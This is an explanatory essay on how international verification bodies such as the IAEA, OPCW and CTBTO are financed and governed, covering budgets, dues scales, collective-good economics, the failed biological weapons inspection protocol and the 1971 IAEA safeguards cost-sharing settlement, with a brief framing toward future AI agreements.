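# Financing and governing international verification of dangerous technologies, from nuclear safeguards to AI

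## What verification bodies do and where their money comes from

International verification bodies check whether states keep agreements on dangerous technologies, using inspections, measurements or data. For example, an inspector weighs uranium at a fuel plant, or a buried sensor records the tremor from an underground explosion. Three such bodies deal with nuclear and chemical weapons today. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies the ban on chemical weapons. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of instruments that would detect a nuclear test. Proposals for international agreements on advanced AI often take these bodies, especially the IAEA, as a model.

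Governments created and fund all three bodies. Every member benefits from knowing that the others are keeping their commitments, but a few states pay most of the bill and hold much of the control. Financing and governing such a body is therefore a separate problem from the technical one of detecting violations.

### How a check works

The IAEA's verification system is called safeguards. Its aim is "to provide credible assurance to the international community" that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to wording quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires its members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The exceptions are the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

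Suppose that a country runs a plant that makes reactor fuel from uranium. The country declares the plant and its stock to the IAEA and keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. Say the plant starts the year with 10,000 kilograms, receives 4,000 and ships 3,900. The books then show 10,100 kilograms. At the yearly stocktaking the operator finds 10,096. Specialists call the difference, here 4 kilograms, "material unaccounted for":

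material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Some difference is normal, because scales are imperfect and uranium sticks to pipes. To test whether the declaration is correct, inspectors take their own measurements and samples, compare them with the operator's records, and assess whether measurement error can explain the difference.

Inspectors must also find out whether a country's declaration is complete, which is harder. A country can account for every kilogram of nuclear material at its declared plant while running a second plant in secret. So inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up stray uranium particles, study satellite images, and look for equipment or purchases that do not fit the declared programme. The IAEA then draws a conclusion about the country as a whole, and its Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35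 member states.

Sometimes the IAEA cannot determine whether a state's nuclear programme is peaceful. In Iran, inspectors had found uranium particles at places the government had never declared. In 2025 the Director General told the IAEA's board that, until Iran helped to resolve the open questions, he could not give assurance that its programme was exclusively peaceful. He also reported a stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In June 2026 he told the board that the IAEA had stopped all field verification in Iran that February (IAEA, 2026). To provide assurance, inspectors need access as well as money, and the inspected state can refuse access or a war can cut it off.

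### The three bodies

The IAEA dates from 1957, when its founding Statute came into force, and had 180 member states in 2025. Verification is only part of its job. The Statute also requires it to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, so its staff help hospitals set up cancer treatment and advise governments on reactor safety. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Of this, €436.1 million pays for operations and €6.0 million for buildings and equipment. Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million, or 39 percent of the operational part.

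That percentage hardly changes. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, a guide by Mayhew and Kirsten from a Vienna research centre, gives a request of €427.7 million a year for 2024–2025, again with 39 percent for safeguards. Its figures for 2014 work out at 38 percent. Safeguards became the largest programme in the late 1970s, as the NPT brought more states and plants under inspection. The real share is probably somewhat above 39 percent, since management and administration take another 22 percent of the operational budget and some of that must support the inspectors.

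The OPCW began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and has 193 member states. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of members' declared chemical weapons, a task that ended in 2023. Much of the routine work now takes place at ordinary chemical plants, because many industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. In its November 2025 budget decision, the OPCW (2025) provided for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. It set 2026 spending at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million (40 percent) for verification.

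The treaty that the CTBTO was set up to verify is not yet in force. States opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in September 1996 and set up a preparatory commission that November to prepare the verification system. The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have no ratification in force. Six of the nine have signed it (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States), and three have not (India, North Korea and Pakistan). The preparatory commission is therefore still in place after thirty years, and it already runs most of the planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified and working to specification, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Seismic stations detect shocks in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen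 in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low sounds in the air, and radionuclide stations catch the radioactive particles and gases that an explosion releases. The commission has 187 member states, all of them signatories of the treaty, and a budget of $139.3 million for 2026.

| Body | Regular budget, 2026 | Share for verification | Largest payers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | €442.1 million | 39% of operational budget | United States 25%, China about 19%, Japan about 7% |
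| OPCW | €82.9 million | 40% of budget | United States about 22%, China about 20%, Japan about 7% |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million | 67% of staff | United States about 22%, China about 20%, Japan about 7% |

The CTBTO draws up its budget partly in dollars and partly in euros and adds the two at a fixed rate of one to one, so the $139.3 million total is not a market value. The CTBTO's 67 percent is the share of staff, not of spending, in its monitoring, data, inspection and quality-control units (218 of 325 people). The payers' shares come from the United Nations scale of assessments, which all three bodies adapt to their own membership. The IAEA shares are base rates, before an adjustment for safeguards costs. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the top payer's rate at 25 percent and reduces most other states' UN rates by about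 4 percent. For the OPCW and the CTBTO, the table shows UN rates as listed in *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which uses the same scale. These rates are approximate because membership differs slightly between the bodies.

Either way, three states owe about half of each budget. China's share of the IAEA's dues has risen by more than half since 2021, when the Congressional Research Service put it at 11.6 percent.

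These are small sums beside what the same governments spend on defence. The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, or about $109 million an hour, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. If a euro is counted as a dollar, the regular budgets of all three bodies add up to $664 million, or about six hours of American military spending. At $1.20 to the euro, it would be about seven hours. This comparison doesn't show how much verification ought to cost, but it does suggest that the size of the bill is unlikely to fully explain a rich member's complaints about it. Part of the explanation may be which budget the money comes from. The US Congress funds the IAEA dues through the State Department's account for international organisations, where they compete with other diplomatic spending and not with military spending.

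### Dues and voluntary money

Members pay through assessed and voluntary contributions. An assessed contribution, or dues, is the share of the regular budget that a member is legally bound to pay. In its guidelines on contributions, the IAEA describes these payments as obligatory for all members and due in full on the first day of the financial year. A voluntary contribution is money or goods that a donor gives beyond its dues, often for a stated purpose. In 2025, for example, the European Union and Italy helped pay for the CTBTO's hands-on training of national experts in Vienna (CTBTO, 2025).

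The IAEA receives two main kinds of voluntary contributions. The first goes into the Technical Cooperation Fund, which pays for projects such as radiotherapy centres in poorer countries. Members agree on a yearly target for the fund and divide it in the same proportions as their base rates. No member has to pledge its share, but a pledge is a financial obligation once made. The second kind, called extrabudgetary contributions, supports work that has no other source of money. Donors need not be states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, joined governments in giving $150 million for a reserve bank of reactor fuel.

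Verification bodies differ greatly in how much they depend on donations. The OPCW expects €80.0 million in dues for 2026, which covers 96 percent of its approved spending. Most of the rest is money left over from 2023. The OPCW notes that such leftovers have historically come mainly from members who paid their dues too late for it to use them that year. By contrast, the IAEA's regular budget covers only 58 percent of its plans for 2026, which total €759 million. Another €129.1 million belongs to the technical cooperation programme. The budget tables list the remaining €187.6 million as "unfunded", meaning work that the IAEA would like to do if donors pay for it.

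Countries that pay large dues can also be large donors. For the 2020 fiscal year, the Congressional Research Service lists an estimated $104.5 million in U.S. dues to the IAEA and $94.8 million in voluntary contributions. Voluntary contributions this large give a country a second way to influence what the staff work on, and the country can withdraw them without breaking any rule.

### How a budget becomes law for the members

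The IAEA budgets in two-year periods, and its 2026–2027 budget illustrates the ordinary cycle. The secretariat, the permanent staff under the Director General, asks its departments what they need and consults governments informally. Staff are the main expense, and the Director General has capped staff costs at 75 percent of the regular budget since 2022. In the first quarter of the year before the period begins, 2025 in this case, he sends a draft to the Programme and Budget Committee, where member states negotiate. A working group with two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, looks for a compromise. Mayhew and Kirsten say that member states usually disagree over the balance between promoting nuclear technology, which many developing countries want most, and safeguards and security.

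In 2025 the members also disagreed over the total. The secretariat had proposed zero real growth, a budget that rises only with inflation, but members agreed on zero nominal growth, which allows no rise at all. The IAEA puts the difference at 3.8 percent a year, or €51.0 million over the two years. The shortfall is €16.8 million in the first year (3.8 percent of €442.1 million) and about €34.2 million in the second, when the budget lacks both years' adjustments.

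The committee meets in early May to settle the figures, and the Board of Governors considers them in June. If the board agrees, it recommends the budget to the General Conference, which includes all members and usually votes in September. Both bodies need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The conference can approve the budget or return it to the board with comments, but it cannot write its own, so seats on the board matter to members that want to influence the budget. After the vote, the Director General writes to each member with the amount it owes. Payment is due within thirty days of that letter or on 1 January, whichever is later.

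Halfway through the two-year budget period, members review the figures, mainly to adjust them for inflation. The draft update for 2027 omits that adjustment for the second time. The G-77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, complained in February that the budget was already below what it considered necessary. When the committee took up the draft in May, the G-77 (2026) again described the missing adjustment as a further cut of 3.8 percent a year.

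The other two bodies set their budgets in much the same way. At the OPCW, the Director-General drafts the budget, an Executive Council of member states considers it, and the conference of all members adopts it, as it did on 25 November 2025. At the CTBTO, an advisory group and a working group examine the proposals before the full commission decides. The commission also chose zero nominal growth for 2026.

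### The decisions that a designer faces

Anyone who sets up a new verification body has to make choices that the founders of these three made decades ago, some of them deliberately and some by copying the United Nations:

1. Why do a few states end up carrying most of the cost, and how far can good design change that?
2. What formula should set each member's share?
3. Should the inspected state, or the industry that makes inspection necessary, pay part of the bill directly?
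4. Who fixes the size of the budget, and what can the body do when members pay late or not at all, a question that became urgent in the cash crises of 2026?
5. Which tasks may voluntary money pay for, and which must depend on dues alone?
6. How should seats and votes be divided between the states that pay most and the states that inspectors visit most?
7. If states agreed on limits for advanced AI, how much checking would those limits require, and what would it cost?
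8. Who should pay for that work?
9. Who should govern it?

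## Why a few states carry most of the cost

Three states owe about half of each body's dues because the United Nations scale sets shares mainly by national income. The scale doesn't fully explain why they pay, since governments chose it and the largest payers have stayed members for decades while complaining about the bill. Economists' explanation is that everyone benefits from verification, and the biggest member may find it worth paying for even if nobody else helps. Another explanation is that large payers are buying things for themselves, such as intelligence about other states. Someone designing a verification body should bind every member to pay a share of the whole if the benefit is common, but should expect large payers to fund the parts they want and neglect the rest if it is private.

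### Assurance as a collective good

A collective good is a benefit that all members of a group enjoy whether or not they paid for it. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, count a good as collective if nobody can feasibly keep non-payers from enjoying it, or if one more user adds little or nothing to its cost. In a small, unequal group, the member that values the good most tends to bear a disproportionate share of the burden. This is how Shimizu (2015), in *Economics of Alliances*, summarises an argument that goes back to Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

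When one member of a group buys a good that everyone shares, it pays the full cost of each extra unit but receives only part of the benefit. In a very large group, each member's share of the benefit is so small that nobody buys anything, which is why governments collect taxes. In a small group, one large member may gain enough to pay for the good alone. It buys only as much as suits itself, and the others then have little reason to add more. They benefit while the large member pays, which economists call free riding.

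Much of what a verification body produces benefits countries whether or not they help pay for it. If inspectors confirm that Brazil's enrichment plant makes only reactor fuel, Argentina is safer, and so is Chile, even if Chile has not paid its dues that year. The risk of detection may also deter a government from cheating, which protects every country it might have threatened. The IAEA would probably struggle to keep its findings from members in arrears, since its restricted reports on Iran have often reached news agencies on the day the board received them.

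A verification body can also suspend a non-paying member's vote, refuse it training or equipment, and stop hiring its nationals. The CTBTO sends signals from its stations to national data centres and could cut off a member that does not pay. The strongest sanction available is to stop inspecting non-payers, but that would defeat the purpose of verification. A government with something to hide would welcome this, and its neighbours would lose the assurance they had paid for.

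### An illustration with three states

Suppose three states, A, B and C, share an inspection budget of *q* million euros. Each values the budget at 2*b*√*q* million, where *b* is 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The square root reflects diminishing returns, since inspectors visit the most worrying plants first and each extra million buys less assurance than the last. An extra million is worth *b*/√*q* million to each state.

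If giving is voluntary, A adds money until another million would bring it only a million of benefit. That happens when 6/√*q* = 1, so *q* = 36. B and C give nothing, because another million would then be worth only half a million to B and a sixth of a million to C. But another million is worth 10/√*q* million to the three states together, which stays above one million until the budget reaches 100 million. Voluntary giving therefore produces about a third of the best budget, and A pays for all of it.

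Dues change the calculation because each state pays only a share *s* of every extra million. It then wants the budget to grow until *b*/√*q* = *s*, which gives:

preferred budget = (*b*/*s*)²

If the three states pay 60, 30 and 10 percent of the cost, in proportion to their benefits, they all want the same amount, 100. If they pay 75, 24 and 1 percent, they want 64, 156 and 10,000 respectively. In the table, a state's net gain is its benefit minus its payment.

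| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary giving, budget of 36: pays | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Net gain | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| Dues of 60/30/10 percent, budget of 100: pays | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Net gain | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Preferred budget | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dues of 75/24/1 percent, budget of 100: pays | 75 | 24 | 1 |
| Net gain | 45 | 36 | 19 |
| Preferred budget | 64 | 156 | 10,000 |

B and C are worse off under proportional dues than when they ride free on A's 36. A could threaten to buy nothing unless they pay, but it would lose its own net gain of 36 if it followed through. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly argue that small members of an alliance often have the stronger bargaining position, because the large member would hurt itself most by withdrawing.

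So A may have to offer a discount. The 75/24/1 shares provide one, leaving A and C better off than under voluntary giving and B no worse off. But A now wants a smaller budget. A cut from 100 to 64 would raise A's net gain by 3 and reduce the combined net gain of the other two by 7. C pays one cent of every extra euro, so it would vote for almost any increase.

Real budget disputes follow much the same pattern. From the 1960s, the major Western contributors consulted in the Geneva Group to restrain spending by international organisations, and in the 1980s they began to press for zero real growth in budgets, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The developing countries that objected to the IAEA's budget in 2026 mostly pay small shares.

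Nobody can observe *b*, though, and a state whose dues depended on it would have reason to understate it. In *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, Findlay (2016) calls the IAEA a bargain but considers valuing its contribution to security a Sisyphean task. People also disagree about who benefits most. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation research centre, argued in The New Atlantis (2011) that states with nuclear weapons should pay the most because they have much to gain from keeping others from getting them. One could equally argue that South Korea gains more from inspections in its region than a distant nuclear power does. National income is a convenient but probably rough substitute for benefit.

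### The evidence from alliances and the United Nations

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on NATO, where each ally decides how much to spend on its own forces. They ranked 14 members by the size of their economies and by the share of national product they spent on defence in 1964. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent.

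They then looked at NATO's pipelines and supply depots, for which the allies had negotiated fixed percentages. The correlation between an ally's national income and the share of that income it spent on these facilities was −0.54, so smaller allies tended to contribute a larger share. By their figures, in 1960 the United States accounted for about 74 percent of the allies' military budgets but only 37 percent of these common costs. This is encouraging for anyone designing a system of dues, but it isn't a clean experiment, because the facilities were in continental Europe and earned foreign currency for their host countries.

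Verification bodies also charge fixed percentages, so the model does not predict that the largest member's dues will be out of proportion to its size. Under the UN scale they are, if anything, low, because the top share is capped at 22 percent and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's income. The model applies more directly to donations and to whether members pay what they owe. Among 97 UN members in 1961, Olson and Zeckhauser found a correlation of 0.40 between the size of a country's economy and how fully it met or exceeded its normal assessment.

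In 2026 the largest members were among the worst at paying their dues. The United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million in OPCW dues by October, according to an expert cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The United States and China were also late in paying the IAEA. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by 26 July the tiny Pacific state of Niue had paid in full, while China had paid in part and the United States had not paid in full.

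The three-state illustration suggests one reason a state might withhold money. A payer whose share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit wants a smaller budget, and by withholding money it can impose a cut that it could not win in a vote. But this cannot fully explain the withholding. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker 2026) notes that the State Department itself describes two of the affected agencies as directly advancing American national security. The model treats a state as a single buyer that weighs costs against benefits, but in practice the officials who value an agency may have little say over whether their government pays it.

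### Contributions that do not add up

The illustration also assumes that contributions add up, so that ten million from one state has the same effect as one million from each of ten. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this rule with two others. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as with a sea wall where each landowner builds one stretch and the water comes in at the lowest. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

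Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall is milder under the weakest-link rule and more severe under the best-shot rule. A landowner who skimps on the wall floods his own field too, while a laboratory that expects another to succeed can save its money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this order experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They also noted that people generally free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts.

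Verification involves all three rules. States' contributions to salaries and laboratories add together. Finding a hidden site from orbit is closer to a best shot, since one state with excellent satellites may spot what a dozen with poorer ones would miss. Access follows the weakest-link rule, because a government that wants a secret plant will build it where inspectors cannot go. When Iran stopped field verification in 2026, openness in Canada or Japan could not make up for it. A rich state can pay for a monitoring station in a poor one, as the CTBTO's members routinely do through their dues, but it cannot so easily buy another government's consent to an inspection.

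### Whether one state has to lead

In the illustration, A buys a budget of 36 because it values verification so much more than the others do. If the same combined value were spread equally across the three states (*b* = 3⅓ each), none would want to buy more than 11 alone. This reasoning is the core of the theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that international cooperation depends on a dominant state. Its supporters had in mind Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States after 1945, when a single power kept world trade relatively open. On this view, a verification body is in trouble once its main sponsor declines or loses interest.

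Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the theory assumes states cannot act together. He distinguished two versions of it. Broadly, in the benevolent version the dominant state provides the good and tolerates free riders, while in the coercive version it makes other states pay. He used simple formal models to show that a dominant state's decline can lead to more of the good and a fairer division of the cost.

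In the illustration, suppose that A declines and B rises until *b* is 4.5 for each, while C stays at 1. Acting alone, either A or B would fund a budget of about 20. If they bargain and split the cost evenly, their joint optimum is a budget of 81, which gives each a net gain of 40.5. Each would get the same gain by riding free on the other's 20, so neither benefits from holding out. When A was dominant, B could ride free on a budget of 36, so it would contribute only at a discount.

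The American and Chinese base rates at the IAEA are now close enough to make Snidal's argument relevant. Snidal shows that two near-equal payers can do better than one patron. They won't necessarily do so, since each might wait for the other to pay first.

The history of nuclear verification fits neither version of the theory neatly. Smith (1987), in *Explaining the non-proliferation regime*, called cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons a serious anomaly for the theory. He argued that power and self-interest could not explain how states had built and sustained that cooperation, and that scholars needed to look at what governments had learned about the danger. This seems plausible, although learning is hard to measure and could be used to explain almost any outcome.

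Zeckhauser later observed that the biggest ally can pressure smaller ones to contribute, and that an appeal to fairness works better when the sums are small. The sums in verification are very small, which may partly explain why most states accept the dues.

### What large payers buy for themselves

Besides the assurance that all members share, a large payer may want benefits for itself, such as influence over what inspectors look at, information about other countries, or limits on a particular rival. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that private motives like these can make an alliance stronger, because they lead members to contribute more than the common purpose alone would justify. Portugal, for example, spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence in 1964, far more than expected for a country its size, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies.

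Individual states had their own reasons to support nuclear safeguards from the start. Smith notes that the United States first ran safeguards itself, under bilateral agreements, and transferred them to the IAEA after the agency had set up its inspection procedures in 1960. The IAEA thus took over a job that the United States already thought worth doing at its own expense.

*International safeguarding as institutionalized collective behavior* (1975) reports that, according to British and American negotiators of the NPT safeguards system, Soviet interest centred on West Germany. Another study cited in the article finds that the spread of nuclear weapons became a secondary issue for the Soviet Union once West Germany had accepted the treaty. It is therefore hard to call Soviet support for safeguards a contribution to a worldwide collective good, even though other countries benefited from it.

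The two explanations overlap too much in the nuclear case to tell which is right. The United States wants both a world with fewer nuclear weapons and a close look at Iran, and the same inspections serve both goals. These motives are easier to tell apart in two other treaties.

### The test-ban network

The United States pays more to the CTBTO than any other state, although it has never ratified the test-ban treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, which suggests that American governments are not paying to support the treaty as a whole.

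The benefit of knowing who tests explains more of why a few states carry most of the cost. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. As a member of the preparatory commission, the United States receives the data that would reveal the next test, even though it has not accepted the ban as binding law. President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret testing, which both deny, so Washington has an obvious interest in sensors on their territory.

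A dispute in the 2000s suggests that the United States was paying mainly for the monitoring stations. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, decided to stop funding preparations for on-site inspections, which can take place only once the treaty is in force, but it kept funding the stations. The Washington Times (2007) reported that by May 2007 the United States owed $38 million for the years since 2002 and had lost its vote. Its share was nearly a quarter of a $100 million annual budget, so its dues for that period would have been well over $100 million, and it had paid most of them.

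The pattern of payment suggests that the administration wanted the data and cared much less about the rest. It also counts against the version of the private explanation in which large payers buy influence. If that were right, losing the vote should have caused alarm, but most of the political appointees who dealt with the matter seemed unworried.

Intelligence can't be the only motive either. The United States operates a large detection system of its own, and a government that wanted only secrets would have no reason to help send the same signals to more than 180 other members. Shared data has a collective value that secret data lacks, because a government that accuses Russia of testing needs evidence that others will believe. Neither explanation accounts well for the changes in American payments over time. The benefits of detection did not fall when a new administration took office, so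 domestic politics is a better explanation for those changes.

India and Pakistan are among the clearest examples of free riding in verification. They have stayed outside the treaty and pay nothing, but each benefits from a network that can show the world whether the other has tested.

### The missing inspectorate for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors, only a support unit with a few staff in Geneva. The Soviet Union showed the need for inspectors by running a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining.

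Such a body would be cheap. If it cost as much as the whole OPCW, the American share would be close to the €17 million that the United States already owes that organisation, which is roughly what it spends on its military in ten minutes. A state that placed even a modest value on the assurance would gain by paying the entire bill itself. On the collective-good argument, we would therefore expect the body to exist.

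The Biological Weapons Convention came close to having a verification system. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, opened these to visits, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. In the spring of 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text, and many governments, including those of the European Union, were ready to work from it. That July the United States announced that it would not support the text, even if it were redrafted. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks ended soon afterwards.

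American officials had three main objections, and the size of the budget was not one of them:

1. They doubted that the visits would catch anyone. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the books, but bacteria multiply. A tank that makes vaccine on Monday can make a weapon on Thursday, and a cheat can clean it before the visit.
2. They feared for secrets. Foreign inspectors might learn about American defences against germ weapons or carry off the methods of drug companies, whose trade association had lobbied against routine visits.
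3. They wanted to protect export controls. Iran and several other developing countries hoped to use the protocol to loosen the restrictions that Western suppliers place on biological equipment.

The first objection, if sincere, would save the collective-good argument, because nobody pays for inspections that produce no assurance. The objection has some force, since counting material doesn't work in biology. But supporters of the protocol expected declarations and visits to make cheating riskier and harder to hide, and never claimed that visits would be conclusive. British officials, who knew the technical problem well, thought that making cheating harder was worthwhile.

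The second objection probably mattered more than its place in the official case suggests. In September 2001 reporters revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. The government said both projects were defensive, but it would have had to explain them to inspectors.

This points to a cost that the three-state illustration leaves out. A state pays for verification in money and also in exposure. If *h* is the harm that a state expects from opening its own sites, it gains from joining only when:

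2*b*√*q* − *sq* − *h* > 0

Under proportional dues, A's net gain was 60. If *h* is 61 for A, it will refuse, even though B and C together gain 40 and could easily cover the shortfall of 1. In the real case, other states could not have compensated the United States through the budget, because American dues would have been so small that even waiving them entirely would hardly have offset the fear of losing defence and trade secrets.

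The burden of inspection on a state's own firms and laboratories doesn't explain everything either. The United Kingdom backed the protocol even though it had a large drug industry and a biodefence laboratory to protect. Nor does that burden explain why the supporters didn't set up a body without the United States, which they could have afforded to do. One obstacle was the custom of deciding by consensus. Another was probably that European firms would have had to admit inspectors while their American competitors did not.

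The NPT negotiators had faced that problem a generation earlier. The 1975 article on safeguarding found that governments argued less about whether inspections infringed their sovereignty than about whether the infringement was fair. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would burden their nuclear industries but not those of the nuclear-armed states. President Johnson helped win them over by offering to open civilian American plants to the IAEA, which the treaty did not require. A German official called the offer essential to his country's understanding of the bargain. In 2001 the United States was the reluctant party, and the protocol's supporters had little to offer it in return.

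## Setting each state's share of the cost

When governments accepted inspections under the NPT around 1970, they still had to agree on who would pay for them. Their agreement, much amended, still shapes what the IAEA charges each member. Members pay mainly according to national income, but the IAEA calculates their shares of inspection costs separately because poorer states refused to pay for inspections on the same terms as its other work. Income has proved a better basis for dues than the alternatives governments proposed, mostly because a state cannot lower its bill by resisting inspection. Relief for poorer states was also reasonable, but for years the members fixed it in money terms and let the list of recipients go out of date. They began phasing out the relief in 2006 and will finish in 2032.

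### How the IAEA calculates a bill

The calculation starts from the United Nations scale, which the General Assembly sets for three years at a time. The scale is meant to reflect "the capacity of Member States to pay", according to the UN draft resolution for 2025–2027. It is based on national income, with discounts for low income per head and heavy foreign debt. Besides the 22 percent cap on the largest payer, the scale sets a minimum of 0.001 percent for every state and a maximum of 0.01 percent for each of the least developed countries, as UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, notes in a paper on its own dues.

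The IAEA adjusts these rates for its own membership and its higher ceiling of 25 percent, which was also the United Nations ceiling until 2000. For members outside the United Nations, it uses notional rates, such as the 0.001 percent that a United Nations committee lists for the Holy See.

For 2026, the UN rates of the IAEA's 180 members add up to 99.965 percent. The IAEA raises the American rate from 22 to 25 percent and leaves the 21 smallest payers at 0.001 percent each. The other members must then supply 74.979 percent of the budget, but their UN rates total 77.944 percent. The IAEA scales those rates down:

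coefficient = (100 − 25 − 0.021) / (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 / 77.944 = 0.96196

base rate = UN rate × 0.96196

China's UN rate of 20.004 percent becomes a base rate of 19.243 percent, and Germany's 5.692 percent becomes 5.475 percent. Almost all of this reduction comes from the higher American rate. If the United States paid 22 percent, the coefficient would be 1.0004, and other states would pay almost exactly their UN rates. The three extra percentage points cost the United States about €13 million in 2026.

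The IAEA then splits the amount it needs from members into two parts. If a dollar counts as a euro, as in the IAEA's own tables, safeguards account for €172.4 million and everything else for €266.6 million. Each member pays its base rate of the second sum. For safeguards, the IAEA sorts its members into three groups:

- 26 members pay exactly their base rate. Most of them joined after the phase-out of relief had begun.
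- 122 "shielded" members pay a set percentage of their base rate. That percentage has reached 100 for all but 41 of them, so most of these states are now shielded only in name.
- 32 "unshielded" members, most of them rich, pay whatever is left.

The unshielded members divide the remainder in proportion to their base rates:

unshielded member's safeguards dues = remainder × (its base rate / total base rates of the 32)

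The IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025), the French edition of the scale, contains the detailed tables. The remainder is €111.4 million and the 32 base rates total 64.552 percent, so the United States owes 25/64.552 of the remainder, or €43.1 million. That is only about €28,000 more than its base rate alone would produce. In earlier decades, the same procedure shifted far larger shares of the cost.

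### The quarrel of 1970 and 1971

Before the NPT, the IAEA paid for its inspections from its regular budget. The safeguards budget was small but growing fast, from about $1.3 million in 1970 to a proposed $1.9 million for 1971. Belgium expected the budget to reach $12.5 million by 1980, and twice that if the nuclear-armed states opened their civilian plants to inspectors.

The IAEA's *One Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1971) records a morning's debate in September 1970 in which states gave several incompatible answers to the question of who should pay. Norway considered international financing the only equitable solution. The Netherlands agreed in principle, but added that the best compromise might be one that left everybody equally dissatisfied. South Vietnam called financing the most difficult issue still open and warned against charging poor countries dues far too high for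 their resources. France, which had not joined the NPT, wanted a separate budget for inspecting commercial plants, paid for by the states whose agreements required the inspections.

Belgium pointed out that the members of the IAEA and the parties to the NPT were not the same states. Some IAEA members would have to pay for a treaty they had declined to join, while some parties to the treaty were not IAEA members and would pay nothing. Belgium suggested a compulsory fund outside the regular budget, divided into three parts. The nuclear-armed states would pay a share perhaps 1.5 times their share of the regular budget, in return for their privileges under the treaty. All parties would pay the second part on the UN scale. States without nuclear weapons would divide the rest according to how far they had developed their nuclear industries.

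The IAEA's board had set up a Safeguards Committee, open to all members, to work out the terms of inspection. Ungerer (1971), who represented West Germany in Vienna, writes in *Safeguards* that the states on the committee that had not signed the NPT mainly wanted to make sure its inspections would cost them nothing, and that a number of developing countries that had joined the treaty sided with them. The committee settled the matter in the spring of 1971, and the General Conference adopted the result that September.

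The IAEA's 1971 resolution, *Assessments of Members' Contributions Towards the Agency's Administrative Expenses*, kept safeguards in the regular budget but set a separate scale for sharing their cost. A member qualified for relief if its national product per head was less than one third of the average for the ten richest members. The other members paid the rest in proportion to their base rates. Treaty parties outside the IAEA would reimburse it under their own agreements.

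A member with relief always paid at least a minimum, equal to its 1971 rate applied to the 1971 safeguards budget. It paid more only if two other amounts were both above that minimum, and then it paid the smaller of the two. One was half its ordinary share of safeguards. The other was about 17 percent of its dues for everything else. If *r* is the member's base rate, *S* the safeguards budget and *N* the rest of the budget:

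safeguards dues = the larger of (*r* × *S* in 1971) and (the smaller of ½*rS* and 0.17*rN*)

A country with a constant rate of 0.1 percent has a minimum payment of about $1,900. If safeguards grow to $10 million and other work to $30 million, half its ordinary share of safeguards is $5,000 and 17 percent of its other dues is $5,100, so it pays the lower amount, $5,000. If safeguards then double to $20 million and other work stays the same, it pays $5,100, about a quarter of its ordinary share. The 17 percent limit therefore protected poorer members if inspections grew faster than the technical help they had joined the IAEA to get.

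The settlement applied whether or not a member had joined the NPT. A poor state outside the treaty got relief because it was poor, while France, also outside the treaty, paid in full. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, writing alongside Ungerer, said the approach recognised safeguards as beneficial to all members. It also meant that a member's dues did not have to change whenever that member joined or left a treaty.

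The resolution also records an understanding that nobody would cite the arrangement as a precedent, inside the IAEA or in other organisations. It is hard to know how much this clause mattered. The OPCW and the CTBTO, which came later, have no shielding like the IAEA's. But the exception lasted for decades inside the IAEA, and members that receive a discount have an obvious reason to defend it.

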